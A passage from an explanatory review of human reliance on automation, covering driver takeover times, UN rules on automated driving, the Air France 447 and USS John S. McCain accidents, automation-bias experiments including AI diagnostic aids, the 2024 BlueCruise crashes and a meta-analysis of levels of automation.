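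In comparisons within the same study, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, while a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29 seconds. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over than the first. This affects how the whole literature should be read, because most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, whereas a driver on the road may not have taken over for months.

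Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which each influence multiplies the predicted time. The model predicts 2.15 seconds for a baseline of an urgent situation with an audible prompt, a visual task, free hands and no other traffic to consider. A handheld device multiplies this by about 1.26, and other road users multiply it by about 1.20. With both, the prediction is about 3.3 seconds.

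Even this figure is an average, and the drivers who crash are likely to be the slow ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of drivers take over within 3 seconds, one in six needs more than 5, and the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for response times with a long tail of slow ones. The average would be about 3.4 seconds, but about 5% of drivers would be too late if 7 seconds were available, and about 1% if 10 were. Real drivers may be late more often than this. Studies generally leave out drivers who never responded, and very few studies used real cars.

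Later syntheses support some of these findings better than others. Shi and Bengler looked only at automation that lets the driver do other things. They expressed differences in takeover time as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread among people. Having to put something away before taking over had an effect of 0.63, meaning the average driver who had to do so was slower than roughly 73% of those who didn't. Doing a visual task rather than a non-visual one had an effect of 0.33. They also warn that experiments in which people only monitor the automation will underestimate takeover times, since most people want automated driving so that they can do something else.

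A review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, also found that drivers take longer to take over when they have more time available and that prompts shorten takeover considerably. It found shorter takeover times in heavier traffic, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that traffic added about half a second. Heavy traffic may keep some drivers alert while giving all of them more to check, so the net effect could vary with the experiment. Car designers can't treat any of these averages as a constant of human performance.

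### Why a fast response is not enough

The 51-study review also found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and steering, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes. Haste may not have caused all of this, since an emergency requires a fast, forceful response. Still, a short takeover time is poor evidence of a good takeover. In a 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers could take over within a couple of seconds whether they had five seconds or seven, but those with five braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots.

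In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues tried to measure what happens after the first response. Twenty people drove in a large moving-base simulator at the University of Iowa while answering trivia questions on an iPad. The car could prompt them to take over, with 5 or 10 seconds' notice, at roadworks, missing lane lines, a sharp curve or a slow vehicle. They took over in 4.13 seconds on average.

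Their driving took much longer to settle. Eye tracking showed that the share of time they spent looking at the road ahead often took more than 20 seconds after the takeover to return to normal. Fine steering corrections varied more in the first 30 seconds than in the next 30. The researchers inferred a gap of 15 to 25 seconds between physically taking over and driving normally, during which a driver might miss a hazard.

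This gap seems likely to be real, but its length is uncertain. Each gaze reading covered a 17-second window, so readings soon after the takeover probably still included time spent looking at the iPad and would have lagged even if the driver looked up at once. In some cases gaze never reached the chosen threshold, and the researchers extrapolated. The steering data don't have the same problem, and an earlier simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues also found that drivers needed about 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 to stabilise it completely.

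The researchers in the Iowa study did not measure situation awareness, and they treated visual attention only as a minimum requirement for it. They also did not stage any emergencies during the gap, so the experiment does not show how many hazards drivers would have missed.

### What the rules require of the car

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, sets requirements for cars that keep their lane and control their speed on motorways while the driver does something else. It first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes.

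When the automation can't continue, the car must issue a transition demand, a prompt to take over that escalates if the driver doesn't respond. Meanwhile the car keeps driving. For a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop safely if the driver does nothing. For an unforeseen event, it must come as soon as the car detects the problem.

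If the driver doesn't respond to a transition demand, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. It must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the start of the demand before beginning the manoeuvre, but it may begin immediately if there is a severe failure. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

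At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the usual limit for the manoeuvre, it needs about another 160 metres to stop. A transition demand for a motorway exit therefore has to start more than half a kilometre before the exit, which is easy with a map but hard with cameras alone.

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to put down a phone and take the wheel, but it is less than the Iowa estimate of the time they need to drive normally again. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring an attention check. If a driver takes hold of the wheel after a transition demand, the automation switches off only once the car has confirmed, for example from gaze, that the driver is attentive. This prevents a handover to someone still looking at a tablet, although a driver who has just looked up could pass the check.

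UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. The driver must be ready to intervene at any moment, without a guaranteed 10-second transition. The car must monitor the driver's engagement, warn the driver when it lapses, and eventually stop if the driver doesn't respond.

### Air France 447

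An airliner can't stop in its lane, and its autopilot can disconnect with no notice at all. This happened on the night of 1 June 2009 to an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) gives the sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
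| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, then the autothrust. The pilot flying says "I have the controls" |
| 02:10:10 | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 02:10:16 | The other pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 02:10:36 | The airspeed on the left display is valid again |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| 02:11:42 | The captain returns to the cockpit at about this time |
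| 02:14:28 | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air so that the computers can calculate airspeed. The measured speeds fell suddenly and no longer matched one another. Without reliable airspeed, the autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". A control law is the set of rules the computers use to turn the pilot's sidestick inputs into movements of the control surfaces. This form of alternate law lacks the hard limit that prevents a stall in normal law, and it changes how the aircraft responds in roll.

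The withdrawal left the pilots flying by hand at high altitude, without reliable airspeed or protection against a stall. It also had small direct effects on the flight. The aircraft rolled to 8.4 degrees in two seconds without any input, and the altitude display falsely showed a loss of about 300 feet. Engine thrust stayed slightly too low for level flight until the crew adjusted it.

The pilot flying took over almost instantly, which would be an excellent takeover time in a driving experiment. But he moved the stick from side to side almost to its limits and also pulled back, raising the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. BEA attributes his violent first inputs to surprise and a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. He may also have been trying to regain the 300 feet, but the investigators could not establish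 why he kept pulling back.

The climb and then the stall resulted from these inputs, not from the loss of airspeed data itself. One airspeed display was working again 15 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. The other pilot had noticed the climb and told the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. When the warning sounded, he applied full thrust and pulled back again, and neither pilot ever mentioned the stall.

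Earlier crews had lost airspeed data on this type of aircraft and stayed close to their flight path, so the withdrawal of automation alone was not enough to cause a crash. But those crews had often failed to apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and almost all who heard a stall warning had considered it irrelevant. The pilots of flight 447 had the same weaknesses, and their large control inputs left them much less room for error.

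The automation also kept changing after the first few seconds, so not everything that happened from then on can be attributed to the crew. The failure display listed consequences, such as the loss of autothrust, but no message identified the airspeed problem. The flight director bars disappeared and reappeared several times. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning, they came back in a mode set for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, and BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow them. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and that warning, which made other sounds harder to notice.

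The stall warning became misleading. It depended on the measured angle of attack, which the computers rejected whenever measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. The warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds, while the aircraft was deep in a stall. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could make the data valid again and restart the warning. At least twice when it restarted, the pilot flying pulled back, and the warning stopped. The captain, who had missed the first minute and a half, heard it start and stop without knowing why.

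The crew noticed the disconnection before they noticed its cause, and the pilot flying acted before either of them understood the situation. BEA found the same problem in the assumptions behind the aircraft's safety case, which required pilots to control the flight path first and then diagnose the failure and find the right procedure. When the crew failed to control the flight path, its changes made the failure harder to diagnose, and they did not complete the second step either.

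### The USS John S. McCain

The Air France crew knew at once that the autopilot had stopped, but the crew of the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain believed they had lost steering when they had only moved control of it to another console. On 21 August 2017, the ship was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait when it turned into the tanker's path. The collision killed 10 sailors and injured 48, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

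The helmsman had been controlling both steering and engine thrust. The commanding officer ordered another sailor to take over the thrust at the neighbouring console, called the lee helm. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* reports that, while shifting the thrust, someone on the bridge unintentionally transferred the steering as well. Professional Mariner puts this at 05:20:39, a little over three minutes before the collision. The helmsman found that the wheel no longer worked and reported a loss of steering. Steering was available throughout, but the sailor who had control of it didn't know.

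This was a control deficit, and the ship began to turn slowly to port. The commanding officer ordered the crew to slow the ship, but the throttles for the two propeller shafts were not linked, and the lee helmsman pulled back only the port one. The US Naval Safety Command explains that the difference in shaft speeds made the ship turn faster.

Attempts to recover the steering added to the confusion. The Diplomat (2017) reports that control moved five times in two minutes among the wheel, the console next to it and an emergency station at the stern. At each transfer the rudders moved to the angle set on the new console. Sailors are supposed to match their console to the ordered angle before they take control, but these sailors didn't. The stern station was already set to 33 degrees of left rudder when it took over, according to the Naval Safety Command.

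The accidental transfer was possible because the steering system was in "backup manual" mode, which let one person at one console transfer control alone. In normal mode, a transfer required two people to act. The captain often ordered backup manual because he distrusted the system, gCaptain reports. Technicians had installed it about a year earlier, and it had produced many steering alarms, most of them false. His distrust was understandable, but withdrawing some of the automation also removed the safeguard against an accidental transfer.

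The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It found that the mode was only a contributing factor. The crew also failed to follow the emergency procedure for a loss of steering, which required them to warn nearby ships. A sailor who knew the consoles well would probably have checked which one had control before assuming that the steering had failed. One crew member later said he didn't know what many of the system's functions were for.

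### What a clear transfer needs

Pilots pass control to each other with a short spoken exchange. In the version the FAA teaches, the pilot giving up control says "you have the flight controls", the other replies "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats the original words. The first pilot keeps flying until the reply comes, so someone is always flying. The exchange also prevents both pilots from steering at once.

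On the McCain, the sailors would also have had to name the function in such an exchange. The order was to move thrust, and "I have control" could have meant thrust, steering or both. The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes the two helmsmen as confused about "who had control of what". The receiving sailor should therefore check the console, match its settings to those of the console giving up control, and then state which functions he or she now controls. A small test movement, with someone watching the rudder indicator, would then confirm that the transfer had worked.

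When the autopilot disconnected, the Air France crew properly established who was flying. The pilot flying announced that he had the controls, and his colleague acknowledged it. But they never agreed on what he was trying to do. He didn't state a target for the flight path, and his colleague told him to descend without giving a pitch angle or an altitude. BEA considers those instructions imprecise, though sufficient for the first moments if he had followed them fully. A better transfer would have included the most important limitation and a target, for instance that the airspeed was unreliable and that he should hold a particular pitch and thrust.

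Automation can take part in a similar exchange only if it still works. A car that issues a transition demand can keep driving until the driver has accepted the task, much as the first pilot keeps flying until the reply. An autopilot that has lost its airspeed data disconnects first, and the crew has to complete the rest of the handover while flying by hand. Designers can provide this overlap for limits that the automation can detect in advance, but for sudden failures they have to rely more on what the crew has practised.

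Each crew member must also be able to take control without the other's agreement, in case the other is confused or incapacitated. The McCain's crew did not use the ship's emergency override button for the steering, according to the NTSB findings that PassageMaker reproduces. On an Airbus, either pilot can take priority by pressing a button on the sidestick. The button is important because the two sticks don't move together, and one pilot can't easily see what the other is doing. At 02:11:37 the more experienced co-pilot of flight 447 said "controls to the left" and took priority. The pilot flying took it back almost immediately and said nothing. About two minutes later, both were moving their sidesticks at the same time.

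## Why crews rely too much or too little on a decision aid

The captain of the McCain distrusted his ship's steering system, so he ran it in a mode with fewer safeguards. The pilot flying Air France 447 probably relied too much on automation when he tried to follow flight director bars that had reappeared with dangerous guidance.

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an aid will be right, whereas reliance is a behaviour, which means acting on the aid's output without checking it or doing nothing because it gives no alert. A busy pilot may rely on a fuel computer she doesn't trust. Another pilot may trust it completely but still check it because the airline's procedure requires it. Asking operators how much they trust an aid is therefore a poor substitute for recording what they do with it.

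Trust seems to depend at least as much on the machine as on the person. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) found that trust correlated at 0.41 with characteristics of the automation and at 0.16 with characteristics of the user. But in studies that compared groups, the two had effects of about the same size.

Complacency means checking automation less often than its possible errors warrant. Automation bias is a decision error in which the operator misses a problem that the aid doesn't flag, or follows its advice when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Complacency is one cause of automation bias, but operators can check everything and still follow wrong advice.

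### Errors of omission and commission

An error of omission is a failure to act because the aid gave no warning. Suppose fuel is leaking from one wing tank, and a software fault stops the caution message from appearing. The gauges show that one tank is emptying faster than the other, but the pilots don't look at them because they expect a message if anything is wrong. The autopilot makes this error more likely by holding the wings level as one side gets lighter. According to AVweb, a US general aviation safety committee has warned that autopilots can mask fuel imbalances, ice and faulty sensor inputs in this way.

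An error of commission is following wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) in which an aid told pilots whether ice had formed on the wing or on the tailplane. The recoveries are nearly opposite, because a pilot lowers the nose if the wing has stalled but pulls back if the tailplane has. Pilots with the aid made considerably more correct decisions when it was right, but did worse than pilots without an aid when it was wrong. This was mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

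### When it makes sense not to check

Nobody can check everything, so the existence of these errors doesn't prove that the operators checked too little. A simple rule is to accept advice unchecked when:

p·L < C

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, L is the loss that a check would avoid, and C is the burden of checking, including the attention it takes from other tasks. Suppose that C is 1 and L is 500. If the aid is wrong once in 1,000 times, the expected benefit of checking is 0.5, so the pilot should accept the advice. If it is wrong once in 100 times, the expected benefit is 5, so the pilot should check. A check that comes too late to avoid the loss has no benefit.

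In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a similar objection to much of the research on complacency. They argued that an operator who misses a failure may still have been checking at the best possible rate. For example, if the best schedule is to check a reliable gauge once a minute, and a fault shows for only 20 seconds, the operator will miss two faults in three. Researchers therefore have to work out how often the operator should have checked before calling anyone complacent.

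This is a strong objection, but the rule covers only one way the aid can fail. The aid may also stop working altogether. A pilot who has been checking the fuel computer against the gauges will then know roughly how much fuel remained a few minutes ago. One who hasn't will have to work everything out from the beginning, probably while dealing with whatever caused the failure.

The rule can include this. Let s be the chance that the aid stops before the next check, and U the extra loss if it stops while the operator is unready. Accepting the advice is then sound only when:

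p·L + s·U < C

In the first example p·L was 0.5. If s is one in 2,000 and U is 2,000, the second term adds 1, and the total of 1.5 is now enough to justify a check. This is a simplification, because readiness comes more from a habit of checking than from any single check. But it shows how a pilot can be right to accept each piece of advice, judged by whether the advice is correct, and still be out of the loop when the advice ends. Experience won't easily correct this, because most operators never see the loss represented by s·U until the aid stops.

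### Experiments on missed failures and wrong advice

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave 24 people a simplified flight task. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel, while automation monitored the engine gauges and handled malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the automation missed.

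For some participants, the automation handled the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute period, either 14 or 9. For others, it alternated between 14 and 9. Participants caught about 33% of the malfunctions the automation missed when its reliability was constant, and about 82% when it varied. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, participants caught nearly all of the missed malfunctions in both conditions.

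The second result fits the reliance rule, because people give up less by checking the gauges when they have nothing else to do. The first is harder to explain as a sensible saving of effort. Averaged over the two constant levels, the automation missed the same number of malfunctions for both groups, and it failed far more often than any certified cockpit system would. Moray and Inagaki's objection still applies, since the experimenters hadn't established how often people ought to have checked. But an optimal schedule of checks seems unlikely to miss two thirds of such frequent failures.

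Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people with and without an aid in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students flew a simple simulated mission while monitoring gauges that were always correct. Half of them also had an aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention and gave instructions for responding. The aid was usually right, but it failed to report six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unreported events, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, even though correct gauges in front of them contradicted it.

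Manzey and colleagues also measured what people looked at before they decided. Their participants managed the simulated space capsule life-support system from the first section. In the first experiment, 42 engineering students had an aid that diagnosed each fault, and 14 had none. The aid was right about 18 faults in a row and then wrong about one. On that fault, 18 of the 42 aided students ordered the wrong repair, compared with one of the 14 unaided students. The aid came in three versions, and the share of students who ordered the wrong repair, from 36% to 50%, did not differ significantly between them.

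Students had to click on a reading to see it, so the researchers could count the checks. The researchers had first worked out which readings were necessary to confirm each diagnosis, which gave them the standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for. By that standard, most of the checking was good. While the aid was reliable, students opened about 93% of the necessary readings, and over time they mainly dropped readings that were useful but not necessary. They checked somewhat less when checking took more work, completing 97.6% of the simplest checks and 91.1% of the most laborious ones.

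Yet 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while the students who caught the error slowed down. In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven had followed a wrong diagnosis, and five of them had made all the necessary checks. Four of the five couldn't correctly recall what they had looked at. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much lower.

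The researchers call this "looking but not seeing". The avoidable loss in the reliance rule can therefore be much smaller than it appears, because a check prevents no loss if the operator doesn't take in what it shows. For the same reason, a record that a pilot looked at the right instrument is weak evidence that the pilot knew what it indicated.

### Whether expertise, teams or instructions help

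Most of these participants were students, who have less at stake than professionals. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator, and the pilots missed about 55% of the failures that the automation didn't report. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut down the engine, although the other engine indications were normal. Afterwards, the pilots said that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. About two thirds remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared.

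Adding a second person may not reduce such errors. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events the aid didn't report and to follow its wrong instructions. One explanation is that two people looking at the same message don't check it independently, particularly if each assumes that the other has looked at the gauges.

Instructions had mixed results. Training that explained automation bias reduced errors of commission in the 2000 study but not errors of omission. This makes sense, because a person can question wrong advice but has no cue to start checking when the aid misses a failure. In their experiments, Manzey and colleagues warned every student that the aid was imperfect and told them to check each diagnosis, but this general warning did little. In the airline study, pilots who felt personally accountable for how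 they used the automation checked more and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and careful pilots may simply feel more accountable.

Studies of AI aids have found the same pattern, though the most detailed ones come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists were right about 80% of the time at every level of experience. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among the inexperienced and to 46% even among the very experienced.

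Training in AI may not remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, doctors who had completed a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a chatbot. Those given some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73%, while those given advice with no planted errors scored about 85%.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to those in a cockpit or control room. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Because this was a survey with nothing at stake, it is weak evidence of how strong the effects would be in an operations room.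 The results still suggest that a short introduction to an aid could move some people from too little reliance to too much.

### Ignoring an aid that is right

Underuse is failing to act on good advice, or switching off an aid that would have helped. Its most familiar cause is false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the hazard is rare. Suppose a hazard arises in one of every 1,000 monitoring periods, and an alarm detects 99% of hazards but also sounds in 1% of safe periods. In 100,000 periods, it will sound 99 times when there is a hazard and 999 times when there is none. About ten in eleven alarms are therefore false, even though the device classifies 99% of periods correctly.

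A crew that hears mostly false alarms will start to doubt them. In laboratory studies by James Bliss and colleagues, most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true, so they ignored about three quarters of alarms that were right only a quarter of the time. Matching responses to accuracy in this way is usually a mistake. The reliance rule also applies to relying too little on an aid, so a crew should respond when the chance that the alarm is right, times the loss that responding would avoid, exceeds the loss that responding would cause. In the example, the chance is 9%, so responding is worthwhile if the avoidable loss is more than about 11 times the loss from responding. An unnecessary climb uses some fuel and causes some disruption, and the loss from a mid-air collision is vastly more than 11 times that. When there is time for a quick check, checking is better than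 obeying or ignoring the alarm.

Real crews sometimes discount alarms, as the earlier A330 crews did when they considered their stall warnings irrelevant. But false alarms don't always lead people to ignore true ones. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) analysed almost 500 conflict alerts at five US air traffic control centres, where nearly half of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones. They often acted before the alert sounded, which suggests they were watching the traffic themselves and using the alert as a backup.

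An aid's mistakes can do lasting damage to trust, especially when they come early. In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found that people initially trusted an aid for spotting camouflaged soldiers, but distrusted even reliable versions after seeing them make errors. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when that reliance wasn't warranted. Poornima Madhavan and colleagues later found that errors on tasks people find easy are especially damaging. An operator who sees an aid miss something obvious probably concludes that it must be worse at difficult cases, but the cases that are difficult for a person can differ from those that are difficult for a machine.

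Some distrust is useful, however. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, half of the students saw the aid fail on their very first fault. In the groups that worked longest with the aid, this sharply reduced trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But the students kept checking after their trust had recovered, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

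These students did not take significantly longer to decide, so they gained protection with little delay. They kept accepting the aid's correct diagnoses, so they had not become prejudiced against it. Distrust becomes underuse when the operator rejects advice without being able to check it, or switches off the system, as the McCain's captain partly did. The experiment lasted hours, so it can't show whether the students' caution would survive months of faultless service.

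### The two BlueCruise crashes

False alarms also influence what designers make an aid do, and this can leave a gap that matters only if the operator is relying on it. Two fatal crashes in 2024 involved such a gap. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit stationary vehicles on a motorway at night while BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance, controlled its speed and steering. The driver of a car with BlueCruise may let go of the wheel on approved roads but has to keep watching the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructed both crashes from the cars' records:

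| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone | 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone |
| Alerts to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Driver's gaze in the last 5 seconds | 4 seconds on the central screen, 1 second on the road | Toward the windscreen, probably at a phone |
| Car's assessment of the driver | Attentive | Attentive |
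| Braking or evasive steering | None by driver or car | None by driver or car |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

The San Antonio driver had bought his car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. He was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. A Honda was stopped in the middle lane of a straight, lit road. Investigators couldn't establish why, although its driver had about four times the alcohol level at which Texas law presumes intoxication. The Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. Shortly before, another driver, who was controlling her own speed, had come upon it and changed lanes in time.

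The second alert sounded when the Ford was still about 270 metres from the Honda, after the driver had looked away for at least five seconds. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road only three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He later told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The car gave no further alert because any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted its five-second timer. In total, he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

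The Philadelphia driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the state's legal limit, and had also used cannabis. A disabled Toyota Prius was in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A car ahead of the Ford swerved around them and crashed into the barriers, but the Ford's driver took no action.

An image from the car's camera, taken two seconds before the impact, shows her holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel. When the investigators put another driver in the same position, the monitoring system classified a gaze at the phone as a gaze at the road. Her speed also shortened the time she had to see the Elantra, which the road's curve would have made visible for about 5 seconds at 71 mph and 7.9 seconds at the speed limit, though the swerving car may have blocked her view for some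 of that time.

Each car had three functions that might have responded. The first was adaptive cruise control, which BlueCruise uses to keep a safe distance. Ford designed it not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. The sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stopped car, and Ford was concerned that needless sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. The second was automatic emergency braking, which required high confidence from radar and camera together. In Philadelphia, the system registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and never requested braking. The third was the collision warning, which required less confidence, but the system requested it only in the last 0.2 seconds before impact.

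The San Antonio car saved less data. Its records show only that emergency braking was switched on and that the car never requested it. Ford told investigators it would not expect current radar and camera systems to react to a stationary vehicle under such conditions.

This exposes a weakness in how people apply the reliance rule. A driver estimates p from experience, and after 12,000 miles in which the car slows properly for moving traffic, will think p is tiny. But p was close to 1 when the car approached a stationary car at 75 mph on a dark motorway. An average over all situations is the wrong number to use, but drivers can hardly do better unless someone tells them where the aid is weak. At the hearing, the board's vice chair complained that carmakers disclose such limits only in the owner's manual, the Associated Press reports. Ford's manual contained general warnings but didn't mention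 that, above 65 mph, cruise control would not slow for stationary vehicles.

The NTSB found that overreliance contributed to both crashes, meaning that the drivers used the automation without properly monitoring it or in situations it was not designed for. In San Antonio, it attributed the driver's distraction to overreliance and named the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it attributed the crash to alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction caused by overreliance and misuse. It also named Ford's decision to let the system operate so far above the speed limit as a contributing factor.

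Skores reports in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that it would seriously consider the recommendations. Ford's reply is compatible with the findings, because the cars largely did what Ford designed them to do, but it doesn't answer the criticism that the design let a driver look away repeatedly at speeds at which the car would not slow for a stopped vehicle. Ford's advertising didn't help. The board's chair showed a commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct an orchestra with her eyes closed.

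The investigators interviewed neither driver, so their finding of overreliance is an inference. People also crash while looking at navigation screens and phones in cars without automation, and a drunk driver might have hit the Elantra in any car. The evidence of overreliance is stronger in the San Antonio case, where the driver was apparently sober, knew the system, and kept looking away after two alerts. Even so, nobody can know how long he would have looked at the screen if he had been steering.

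Comparisons of the same task with and without automation are more informative on this point. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies (19 on real roads and 22 in simulators) with 1,482 participants in total. With partial automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, but their mental workload did not differ significantly from that in manual driving. Drivers may be using the attention that automation frees for other activities, or supervising the car may be about as demanding as driving it.

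The individual studies have mixed results. In one, drivers took longer glances at the touchscreen but spent no more time looking away overall. Several suggest that drivers do more side tasks as they become familiar with the automation. In one road study, drivers with experience of partial automation did more side tasks when it was on. In another, which followed ten drivers for four weeks, drivers handled their phones more in the later part of the study. We would expect this from the reliance rule if people lower their estimate of p with every uneventful trip.

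Drivers who look away more may not necessarily crash more, because the car is also keeping its lane and its distance. The NTSB cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that cars with partial automation crashed no less often than similar cars that had only warnings and emergency braking. The study covered Nissans and BMWs from 2013 to 2019, which are older than the hands-free systems. Inattention that cancels out the automation's benefit may explain this result, or automatic steering may simply add little safety.

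## Whether more automation makes its loss harder to handle

An operator who has stopped checking an aid will be poorly prepared when it fails. It seems to follow that the more of a task automation does, the worse people will cope without it. To test this, researchers have to give people different degrees of automation, make the automation fail in every case, and compare how people manage afterwards. An experiment that only compares having an aid with having none can't show whether the degree of automation matters.

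Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an early experiment of this kind in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey in five versions of the task. In the first, they decided alone. In the others, they had an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. The system offered suggestions in the second version, made the choice but needed the person's consent to act in the third, acted unless the person vetoed its choice in the fourth, and did everything in the fifth. Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to decide unaided.

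People who had been using full automation took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness than people who had been working manually. They noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the cause was a shift from actively working with information to passively receiving it. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm, so people came to cite the experiment as a reason to give machines a medium share of the work.

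### Pooling 18 experiments

Other experiments had different results. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which Endsley published with David Kaber four years later, reported that people recovered badly from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the actions, but had better situation awareness if it had been choosing them.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments to look for an overall answer. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers used ranks. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automation, with manual work at the bottom, and then by how well people did. They treated two conditions as tied on performance unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

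Kendall's tau measures how far two such rankings agree. A pair of conditions agrees if the condition with more automation also has the higher score. Tau is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties. It runs from 1, when the rankings match, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other.

Endsley and Kiris compared five conditions, which make ten pairs. If manual work comes out best, full automation worst, and the three conditions in between tie, then the more automated condition does worse in seven pairs, better in none, and the same in three. The corrected formula gives −7/√(10·7), or −0.837, which is the value the meta-analysis lists for their return-to-manual result.

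Onnasch and colleagues averaged these values across experiments:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |

Here p is the probability of getting an average at least this far from zero, in the predicted direction, if the degree of automation made no difference. People with more automation did better while it worked and worse after it broke down. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, after the image in the title of a talk by Wickens (2021), *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*.

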